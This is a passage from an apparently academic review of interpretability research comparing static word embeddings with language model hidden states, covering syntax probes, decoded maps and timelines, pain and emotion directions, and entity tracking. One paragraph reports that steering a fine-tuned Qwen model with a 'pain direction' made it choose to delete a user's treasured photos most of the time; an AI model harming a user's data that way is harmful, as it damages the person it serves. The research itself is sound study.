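An older approach measures how much a word's vectors vary, without testing for particular properties. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) collected each word's hidden states across many sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. He then calculated the largest share of their variance that lay along any one direction, and took this as an upper limit on how well one fixed vector could replace them.

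The hidden states of these models lie in a narrow cone, which complicates the measurement. Between layers 2 and 8 of GPT-2, two random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and in the last layer it is close to 1, the value for vectors that point the same way. A single direction can then account for much of the variance in any collection of vectors, even if the words are unrelated. Ethayarajh therefore measured this share for randomly chosen words and subtracted it. After this correction, a static embedding could explain less than 5 per cent of the variance, on average, in every layer of all three models. Without the correction, the average was also below 5 per cent for ELMo and BERT, but around 30 per cent for layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

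People still quote the 5 per cent figure, but there is some reason to doubt it. If a word's vectors are of similar length, the share explained by the best single direction cannot be smaller than their average cosine similarity. In GPT-2's middle layers, that similarity should be at least 0.6, since vectors of the same word are more alike than vectors of different words, so an uncorrected share of 30 per cent looks too low. The 30 per cent would make sense if the calculation had measured the spread around each word's own average. But that average is the natural choice for a static embedding, so subtracting it would hide most of what a static embedding could explain.

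Ethayarajh also found that *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the most variable vectors, though they have hardly any distinct senses. This variation probably reflects the range of sentences the words appear in.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) divided up the variance differently, grouping hidden states from late layers of 14 models by the token that came next in the text. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lay within these groups, and in GPT-2 XL, 69 per cent did. The figure barely changed over a hundredfold range of model sizes. So most of the variation in these hidden states remains even when the next token, which the models are trained to predict, is held fixed.

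Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tried to separate out what context does to a word. Take *walk*, which can be a noun or a verb. They average a word's hidden states separately for each grammatical class and split each average into parts:

$$M(i,c)=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is the word's contribution, β is the class's contribution, and γ is the part specific to that word in that class. A static embedding for *walk* plus a fixed vector for "verb" could reproduce everything except γ. In six language models, γ was always present and grew from layer to layer.

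Some of γ may come from how networks are built rather than from the language, which makes this weaker evidence of something new. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages that had no such word-and-class effects. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear step, still developed a slight γ, which purely linear networks cannot do. It was detectable in 45 per cent of runs, against the 5 per cent expected by chance.

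### When static embeddings catch up

By the working definitions, a gap is one of degree if it closes when the older method gets more data. The gap in word similarity seems to be of this kind. *One Word Is Not Enough* compares methods on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Word2vec's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.44, and the best static embedding trained on text alone reaches 0.48. The best of seven modern text-embedding models reaches 0.69, with the help of a short prompt before each word. But Numberbatch, a static embedding that also draws on a database of facts about words, reaches 0.64. On two other sets of ratings, which depend more on how related words are than on how similar they are, Numberbatch does about as well as the best modern model or slightly better.

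In a second example, Ethayarajh made static embeddings from BERT by keeping only the first principal component of each word's first-layer vectors across contexts. These embeddings beat both GloVe and fastText on six of nine standard tests of word meaning. In both examples, a fixed vector per word could hold the knowledge that GloVe had not learned from its word counts.

What context adds is harder to judge for whole sentences. In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) trained the same kinds of small network on BERT vectors, GloVe vectors and random vectors, using labelled examples for 15 tasks. The gaps generally narrowed with more examples. With the full training sets, GloVe was 2.7 points behind BERT at spotting names of people, places and organisations, and 0.9 to 6.9 points behind on six sentence-classification tasks, mostly sentiment. But at judging whether a sentence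 is grammatical, BERT scored 51.7 and GloVe was still 40 points behind. BERT's lead over GloVe also tended to be larger on text with ambiguous words or more complex structure.

The extra data went to training the readout, so this result doesn't show that static embeddings caught up. Arora and colleagues kept GloVe's vectors frozen, and the networks on top of them read the whole sentence and learned how to combine its words. With enough examples, such a network can do some of the contextual processing that BERT has already done. This is clear from the random vectors, which contain no information about meaning but came within ten points of BERT on 7 of the 15 tasks. The working definitions call for a different test, which would keep a simple readout fixed and train GloVe on ever larger corpora.

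### Grammar as distance

Linguists often draw the structure of a sentence as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", one link joins *cat* to *moves*, although they are five positions apart. *Fox* is only two positions from *moves*, but the path between them has three links, passing through *chases* and *cat*. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether distances between hidden states reflect distances in the tree.

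Their *structural probe* is a single matrix *B*, the same for every sentence. For words *i* and *j* with hidden states *h*, training adjusts *B* so that

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\;\approx\; d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

where *d*<sub>tree</sub> is the number of links on the path between the two words. The matrix keeps some directions in the hidden states and discards others, and distances in what remains should match the tree. To score the probe, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words of a new sentence by the shortest possible set of links and count how many of the true links they have recovered.

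Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, but there is also a geometric reason to do so. If three words all depend on a fourth, each is one link from the fourth and two links from the other two. With ordinary distances, each pair of the three would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the fourth, which is impossible. With squared distances, the three can lie one unit from the fourth in directions at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction works for any tree if there are enough dimensions.

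Static embeddings cannot pass this test. Swapping the animals gives "The fox that the cat chases moves", which lengthens the path from *cat* to *moves* from one link to three. Fixed vectors give the same distance in both sentences whatever *B* is, so they must be wrong about at least one of them. This is again a provable difference in kind for a stated readout, but the proof doesn't rule out an untrained network, because its vectors also change with the sentence. The more important comparison is therefore how much better a trained model does than an untrained one.

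Hewitt and Manning included an untrained network among their comparisons, using newspaper sentences from the Wall Street Journal:

| What supplies the links | Share of true links recovered |
|---|---|
| A rule that joins each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's fixed word vectors | 26.8% |
| The fixed vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| The fixed vectors, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
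| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

BERT scores 56 points higher than the fixed vectors, but we can't credit that whole gap to what BERT learned about grammar, because the untrained layer more than doubles the fixed vectors' score just by mixing them at random. It mostly recovers a chain of neighbouring words, with a few simple deviations. ELMo's trained layer has the same size and design and scores another 17 points higher, and that gain comes from training. The comparison has no untrained transformer, so we can't divide up BERT's score in the same way.

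If the untrained layer is also injective, its hidden states already determine the sentence and therefore its tree. The 17 points would then measure how much easier training made it to recover the tree with a single matrix, so usable information is the better measure.

### What the structural probe misses

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models, which scored between 76 and 82 per cent. Larger size did not improve the scores. BERT-base recovered 81.5 per cent of the links, while GPT-J, a far larger model with six billion parameters, recovered 78.3 per cent.

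These averages hide large differences between types of link. The probe does best on set phrases such as "as well as" and on auxiliary verbs, and worst on links between whole clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". The distance between the linked words explains much of this, since accuracy drops steeply over the first few words. The probe also recovers fewer links when the governing words are more diverse in meaning. Vigneaux and colleagues measured that diversity with fastText, and it predicted the failures about as well as a measure based on BERT's hidden states. A fully abstract representation of grammar should not depend on which words fill the roles, so they take the result as a sign of limited abstraction.

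Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found similar weaknesses in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. Even adverbs between subject and verb lowered accuracy, by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the two words were three positions apart. On very deeply nested structures, the probe did no better than raw distances between hidden states. Word predictability made almost no difference, so the probe isn't simply picking up common word combinations. Overall, it still did far better than either the raw distances or a rule based on word order.

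The probe itself may cause some of these errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in its training sentences join neighbouring words, which could bias it towards such links. They also note that the models may store syntax in a curved shape that no single matrix can straighten. The probe's failure on *keys* and *cabinet* therefore doesn't show that Llama-2 fails to encode which word is the subject.

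Vigneaux and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with the words in random order. It has the standard RoBERTa architecture, so it can still give a word a different vector in each sentence, and it learned from words that appear together in real sentences. The probe recovered 9.3 per cent of the links, while a random tree over a 20-word sentence would get about 10 per cent. So reading context is not enough to produce tree-like distances, and neither is training on which words share a sentence. But the score is strangely low, since the probe recovered 26.8 per cent even from ELMo's fixed vectors, and the test is worth repeating with a different kind of probe.

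## Do decoded maps, timelines and emotions show a new kind of information?

A *world property* is a lasting fact about a thing, such as Rome's latitude of about 42 degrees north. Unlike a word's grammatical role, Rome's latitude doesn't change from one sentence to the next, so a fixed vector for *Rome* could in principle encode it. Yet some of the best-known evidence that language models go beyond word statistics comes from world properties. Researchers have used probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from hidden states, and more recently emotions and pain.

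### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and cathedrals, and of 37,539 historical figures from the past 3,000 years. Four smaller datasets covered places in the United States and in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They then trained linear probes on the models' hidden states for these names and headlines.

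They scored the probes by R², which is defined as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *y* is the true latitude or date, *ŷ* is the prediction, and *ȳ* is the average. An R² of 0.5 means that the probe's squared error is half what it would be if it always guessed the average. The typical error is only about 29 per cent smaller, since √0.5 is about 0.71. At an R² of 0.88, the typical error is about 65 per cent smaller. Because R² squares the errors, a few large errors can lower it more than many small ones.

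The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.88 on the coordinates of places worldwide, and the largest scored 0.91. For year of death, the scores were 0.79 and 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More flexible probes did hardly any better. Scores for places in New York City were much lower, at 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.36 for the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They added that a map is not yet a model of how the world works, and that they had not shown that Llama-2 uses its map to reason.

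Gurnee and Tegmark also tested the most obvious objection, that the map is in the probe rather than the model. If the hidden states record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples. They therefore left out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the smallest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the probe had seen no places in that country. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a map, since a hierarchy of features for larger regions could have the same effect. Leaving out a century made almost no difference to the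 predicted dates.

### Geography from word counts

None of these tests included static embeddings, although earlier researchers had found maps in simple word statistics. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, counted which words appeared in which newspaper paragraphs, compressed the table to 300 dimensions, and compared the resulting vectors for 50 large American cities. They then arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

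The method received no coordinates at any stage, so it could recover only relative positions. Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that such a map would look just as good with north and south reversed.

A probe trained on real coordinates supplies the missing directions. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained one on word2vec vectors, using a set of 1,645 cities. For cities outside the training set, distances calculated from the predicted coordinates correlated at 0.88 with the true distances. (This isn't comparable to Llama-2's 0.88, which is an R².) Some errors among the countries followed cultural associations. The probe put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, perhaps because people write about them much as they write about the Seychelles and Mauritius. It predicted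 telephone calling codes well, because these follow geography, but did worse than guessing the average on a roughly alphabetical numbering system.

Gurnee and Tegmark cite this literature but say that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That description fits Louwerse and Zwaan's work but not that of Gupta and colleagues.

The first direct comparison between static embeddings and language models had no clear winner. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed word2vec, GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa for the coordinates of 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, word2vec's average error was half that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. Only the larger BERT did better, reducing the error by 56 per cent. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec did best of all. The probes generally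 put cities on the right continent, but their average errors were thousands of kilometres. Llama-2 is far larger than any of these models and does have a clear lead over static embeddings, so we need to know what that lead consists of.

### The same names without the network

Barenholtz's static baseline used the same names, type of probe and train-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark, and replaced only the hidden states with averaged word vectors. It recovered about half the variation in coordinates. For year of death, GloVe, word2vec and fastText reached R² values of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.78 for Llama-2-7B.

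Averaging is a crude way to represent a name, because the average of the vectors for the words in "St. Peter's Basilica" could describe a church in many cities. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each word and each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict both the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. A city and a person with the same name have separate vectors, and no network processes the name. These *entity vectors* were available for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the people. The table compares all the methods on that subset, which is somewhat easier than the full set for every method.

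| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
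| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on places, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. Word averages from the same Wikipedia corpus do much worse. Replacing them with vectors for the right entities removes over half of Llama-2's lead on places.

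Entity vectors compare less well on median error. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 km of the true location, while half of those from entity vectors fall within 2,448 km, roughly the distance from London to Moscow. Pythia has about the same R² as entity vectors but half their median error, probably because R² squares the errors and so gives large ones more weight. Pythia may place most names fairly well and a few on the wrong continent, while entity vectors may be moderately wrong about most names. Whether entity vectors match a language model therefore depends on the measure, and a language model is the better choice for an accurate map.

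The comparison also favors the entity vectors because each name has already been matched to the correct article, while Llama-2 has to identify the entity from the name alone. The place names also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor. Many of the entities are obscure, so giving each one a vector stretches the working limit of one vector per word or common phrase. But the entity vectors show that fixed vectors learned from text can hold most of this information. Identifying the entity may be a large part of what the language model's layers contribute, and that is different from encoding a map.

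### Countries and centuries

To see what Llama-2's remaining advantage consists of, Barenholtz compared the probes with an *oracle*, a predictor that is given each place's true country and always predicts that country's average coordinates. The oracle's R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. An almost perfect R² therefore requires no information about where places lie within their countries.

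Barenholtz next tested whether the probes put places in the right order within a country, by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and then measuring the correlation. On the full set of places, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, against 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2 does clearly better, but the differences it predicts within countries add little to its overall accuracy. Replacing every prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country raised Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

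For historical figures, an oracle that knows the century of death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. No representation orders people well within a century, and Llama-2's correlation there is 0.12. Barenholtz takes this as a sign that Llama-2's lead comes mostly from sorting people into rough periods, which richer word associations could also do, since people from one century share events and vocabulary.

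This argument is weaker than it looks. Differences between centuries account for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the dates, so any gain in R² has to come from putting people in the right century, even if the model has a perfectly good timeline. The correlation within centuries should be more informative, but large errors overwhelm it. The death years have a standard deviation of about 450 years, so an R² of 0.78 implies a typical error of about 210 years. Deaths spread evenly over a single century have a standard deviation of only 29 years. If a model had a real timeline and the probe read it with random errors of that size, the correlation within a century would be about

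$$\frac{29}{\sqrt{29^2+210^2}}\approx 0.14$$

which is close to the 0.12 that Barenholtz found. The weak ordering within centuries is therefore what we'd expect from a blurred timeline, and doesn't count against one. Word associations that change gradually over time could produce it too. Something similar applies to places, since an error of several hundred kilometres is enough to scramble the order within many countries.

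### Removing what static vectors can predict

To remove the information that hidden states share with static embeddings, Barenholtz fitted a linear map that predicts a hidden state from the static vector for the same name, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. This removed at most a third of the variance in the hidden states, but Llama-2's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 on coordinates, depending on the static embedding, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 on year of death. Removing an equally large random part of the hidden states made almost no difference. The original probe therefore relied mostly on information that static embeddings also contain.

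Both kinds of vector carry information about countries, so their overlap might be only that information. Barenholtz next removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the country label alone. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe on the remainder ordered places within countries better than the first probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had mostly fitted the large differences between countries, and removing these let the new probe fit the smaller differences within each country.

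Also removing the part predictable from static vectors lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the ordering within countries remains, which seems to me the best evidence in the reanalysis that Llama-2's hidden states hold geographical detail that static word vectors lack. It would be more convincing with a matching test on entity vectors, which order places within countries better than averaged word vectors do. Historical figures show no such extra detail. Their correlation within centuries was 0.13 after the century labels were removed, and 0.03 after the static part was removed too.

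### Missing continents and periods

When the names are split at random, the probe has nearly always trained on other places in the same country as the one being tested. Barenholtz therefore left out a whole continent at a time, a harsher version of the test with missing countries. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates, so R² was negative. For Llama-2 it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, which means its probe put most American places on the wrong side of the world.

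If longitude were stored along a single direction in the hidden states, a probe fitted on the other continents should have worked on the Americas. Its failure is evidence against a single direction, but the probe could fail in the same way if the map were curved. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved representations of time and space to Llama-2-7B using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's smaller collections.

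The language models did better than the other representations when a period was missing from the probe's training data. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of equal size and left out each in turn. Overall R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, word2vec and the entity vectors. The difference was largest for people who died between 1600 and 1814. When that period was left out of training, the median error was 97 years for Llama-2 and 183 years for GloVe. Llama-2's error was about the same when its probe was trained on people from every period. An R² of 0.19 is still poor, though the first and last blocks lower it because the probe has to predict dates outside its training range.

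### Pain and emotion

Static embeddings can also serve as a control for claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations, from a cut finger to public humiliation, and 100 controls about things like fear, bad news or sunlight on the skin. All 200 ended with "I feel:". They subtracted the average hidden state of the controls from that of the painful sentences to get a "pain direction", then removed from it the strongest patterns of variation among the controls.

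They scored this direction by AUC, the probability that a random painful sentence lies further along it than a random control, where 0.5 is chance. On sentences not used to build the direction, the language models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz used the same method on averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. The static directions also reproduced the language models' overlap between pain and fear, including how it changed with the choice of controls. But they only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas every language model could separate the two.

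In a revised version dated 31 October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran static baselines of their own and confirmed the separation between pain and controls. They also tested 420 short conversations, including some where a user mistreats the model and others where the user is suffering. In the language models, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 higher than the user's suffering on a standardised scale. In the four static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. The language models also scored painful sentences much lower in the third person than in the first, but most of the static embeddings did not.

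Different topics could explain some of this gap, because insults and bereavement use different words. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 of the hostile messages so that users directed the hostility at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". Most of the words stayed the same, but the pain score's rise above neutral conversations shrank by about half. A later experiment swapped the two speakers' roles, and the gap mostly remained. Giving the model a different character, such as a nurse or a talking teapot, didn't remove it either. The direction may therefore track harm to whoever speaks next, and Tagliabue and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it represents the model's own pain.

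These conversations are better evidence of a difference in kind than the AUC scores, because no single word shows who is insulting whom. But the static baseline had little chance of succeeding, because it averages the word vectors and so discards their order. A readout that took the fixed vectors in sequence could use the position of *you* or *I* next to an insult, and might close some of the gap.

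For emotions, Barenholtz revisited a 2026 study by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, which found directions for 171 emotions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew's team used stories that left out the emotion word and its synonyms, so that the directions would capture the concept of the emotion and not just its name. The original stories were unavailable, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written to the same instructions. Using averaged static vectors, Barenholtz matched 41 to 51 per cent of the test stories to the right emotion, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Even directions built only from the vectors of the emotion words got 28 to 33 per cent right.

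A story that never uses the word *grief* can still mention funerals and hospital beds, which appear near that word in other texts, so banning the word cannot rule out word associations. Claude was not tested on these replacement stories, so we can't say how far ahead it would be. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios that change a single quantity and keep the wording almost the same, but these are not a fair test of averaged word vectors.

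### What decoding can establish

For world properties, even a perfect R² would not prove a difference in kind under the working definitions, because we could add two entries to each city's fixed vector and store its coordinates there. A perfect score could at most suggest that training on word pairs never encodes the coordinates well, however much text is used.

Llama-2 learned from about two trillion tokens of text, compared with about 100 billion for word2vec and 6 billion for GloVe, and the effect of this difference has not been tested. Word2vec does better than GloVe on places but worse on dates, and the two were trained on different corpora, so we can't tell from comparing them what more text would do. The results so far are consistent with a large difference in degree. Some researchers still draw a stronger conclusion from decoding alone. For example, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic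 Signals from Language Model Embeddings (2026)* presents its results as confirming that language models "create temporal models".

Causal interventions provide another kind of evidence, but static embeddings can't serve as a comparison here because they have no behaviour to change. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B sentences about a song, a film and a book, each ending in "was written in 19". When they set a single date-sensitive neuron to different values, the predicted decade changed. This is good evidence that the model uses something related to dates, but it could be an association between words and eras, since strengthening that would also change the predicted decade.

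The pain experiments are even harder to interpret. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the hidden states of a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, then had it choose between deleting a user's treasured photos and deleting the user's spam. It chose to delete the photos 94 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they added random directions and never when they added nothing. But when they asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the altered model often picked the harmful one for both, so its choices may not reflect a preference. In 24 of the 25 models, removing the direction had no visible effect on replies to hostile messages.

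A more decisive decoding test, proposed by Barenholtz, would use things whose described location or date differs from what their names suggest. If a story moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the fixed vector for its name still carries the associations of Paris, so a probe that placed the tower in Rome would need information from the story. The test would also have to rule out that the probe succeeded just because the word *Rome* was added to an average of word vectors.

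## Do language models track the state of a described situation?

A word's fixed vector could store the latitude of *Rome*, but not what a particular *box* contains, because that changes from one story to the next. Facts that change with the story make up a *world state*, and static embeddings are more likely to lack them than to lack world properties such as latitude. In the following story, a key moves twice: "Anna puts the key in the box. She moves the key to the drawer. Then she moves the key to the bag."

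Suppose a story ends with the key in the bag. Swapping the words *drawer* and *bag* puts the key in the drawer, but the story still consists of exactly the same words. The average of the words' fixed vectors is therefore the same for both stories. A probe that reads only this average must get the key's location wrong in at least one of them, which proves a difference in kind for that readout.

But naming the last container mentioned solves both stories. The fixed vectors of the last few words would be enough for this, so a convincing test needs stories in which such shortcuts fail. Suppose the key starts in either the left box or the right box, and Anna then either swaps the contents of the two boxes or inspects them. As with the two coloured cards, even a linear probe that reads the fixed vectors in order can't solve every version, because a swap would have to count towards the left box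 when the key starts in the right one and against it when the key starts in the left one.

### Beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for representations of world states in BART and T5, two transformers whose hidden state at each word can reflect the words before and after it. One of their datasets described the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They trained each model to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe on the hidden states at a beaker's first description to pick the true proposition about the beaker's contents after the instructions.

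The probe was right for about 75 per cent of beakers in both models, compared with 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9 per cent for the best probe on an untrained transformer. In a causal intervention, the researchers took two texts, one that drained the first beaker and one that drained the second, and copied the second beaker's hidden states from the second text's run into the first's. The share of T5's next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 38 to 75 per cent.

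The probe's success was mostly trivial. Kim and Schuster (2023) showed in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that in 62.7 per cent of the test cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9 per cent, the beaker had ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" often reveals. The probe was right in 86.8 per cent of these easy cases and in 3.1 per cent of the others. It may simply have copied the first description unless a later instruction drained the beaker. The intervention involved only drained beakers, so it suggests that T5 uses some internal marker that a beaker is empty, but not that it keeps track of what each beaker holds.

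Any probe for propositions needs a similar check, including the "propositional probes" that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 for monitoring a model's world state. If one sentence of the text states the answer, finding that answer in the hidden states doesn't show that the model has combined several events.

### Boxes

Kim and Schuster designed a harder test with seven boxes and 100 objects. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes up to 12 operations that put, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 3 contains". No operation simply empties a box. Their baseline guesses up to three objects at random from those named in the same clause as the box, which is roughly what a model could do using nearby words without their order.

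GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. GPT-3.5, whose training included large amounts of code, consistently beat the baseline. It listed a box's contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases even after seven changes to the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) found a similar contrast among open models. Llama 7B was right about 98 per cent of the boxes unaffected by any operation and 4 per cent of the rest, which is no better than the baseline. The best model, Code Llama 70B, was right about roughly 65 per cent of the affected boxes. Copying explains Llama's results well, but neither copying nor guessing from nearby words can explain Code Llama's.

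### Tidying a room

Lists of numbered boxes are closer to a computer program than to ordinary reading. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories about someone tidying a room, with up to four objects and four containers. Under a time limit, human readers chose the right one of two answers 79 per cent of the time. Pythia reached the human level with 410 million parameters, and two models of about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. Replacing the objects with invented words such as *pothlard* changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go in which containers.

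The models may still have relied on a shortcut, such as finding the last sentence of the story that names the object and taking the container that follows *to* or *into*. This rule correctly answers all eleven of the open questions that Drożdż and Heilbron print as examples, without any record of where the other objects are. The two-answer version, which supplied the result for small models, can be even easier. It compares the probabilities of two continuations, and in some of the examples the wrong one names a container that the story never mentions. A preference for repeated words would be enough to answer those examples, and even averaged static vectors could supply it. Drożdż and Heilbron tested for an effect of recency but reported that analysis only for the human readers.

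The shortcut would fail if an object moved without being named. In the example story from *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), some milk moves with Mary while she holds it and stays in the garden when she leaves. If she is holding the milk and a sentence says only that she went to the garden, the shortcut would miss the milk's move. The paper compares several ways of reading the state after each sentence, including one that applies a fixed update rule to separate predictions to work out where an object is. If that method succeeded, it would be hard to credit the hidden states alone, because the method does part of the tracking. An ordinary linear probe would be more informative about the hidden states.

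### Working out the answer when asked

A model could answer questions about boxes by updating a record of every box as it reads, or by collecting the relevant sentences once it reaches the question. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested these possibilities mainly on CodeLlama-13B, using linear probes on the final word of "Box 1 contains the".

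For objects mentioned in the text, probes that classified whether an object was in Box 1 were right almost 90 per cent of the time, where chance is about 50 per cent. Probes that classified which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object stayed below 30 per cent, where chance is about 12 per cent. A third set accurately detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all. Averaged static vectors were also enough for that last task, but not for identifying which of the mentioned objects were in Box 1. The hidden state at *the* therefore contains information about the box in question that a bag of words lacks, but not a usable record of what all the boxes contain.

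The model seemed to gather the relevant information in parallel, and it did not work through the operations in order from layer to layer. It handled removal with a crude shortcut, marking an object as removed regardless of which box the text named. Tang and colleagues realised that if the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", this shortcut should make the model wrongly leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark at one layer restored the hat in 66 per cent of CodeLlama's failures.

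This is strong evidence for a local heuristic, at least in the smaller model. The larger model sometimes does better. When the text described an object being removed from one box and later put into another, CodeLlama still left the object out 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B.

Tang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study in which small transformers trained on sequences of rearrangements combined the steps across layers. They suspect the boxes task doesn't encourage this because each operation names the object it affects.

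### Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input was the list of squares played in each game, without the board itself.

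Othello-GPT's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still 0.02 per cent when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves.

In Othello, a square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so the set of moves, regardless of order, shows which squares are empty, and a linear readout of fixed vectors could recover this. The colours of the discs depend on the order of the moves and on every disc flipped along the way. The last few moves aren't enough to determine them, since a disc can keep its colour from much earlier in the game.

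Linear probes trained to classify each square in Othello-GPT's games as black, white or empty misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A small neural network used as a probe reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained version of the model. Because the linear probes did so much worse, there was some doubt about whether Othello-GPT represented the board or the more powerful probe was working it out.

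*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely resolved the doubt by changing the labels. When discs were labelled as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") instead of black or white, a linear probe was right about 99.6 per cent of squares. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This rule has the same form as the matching cards, so a linear probe can distinguish "mine" from "yours" but fail to distinguish black from white.

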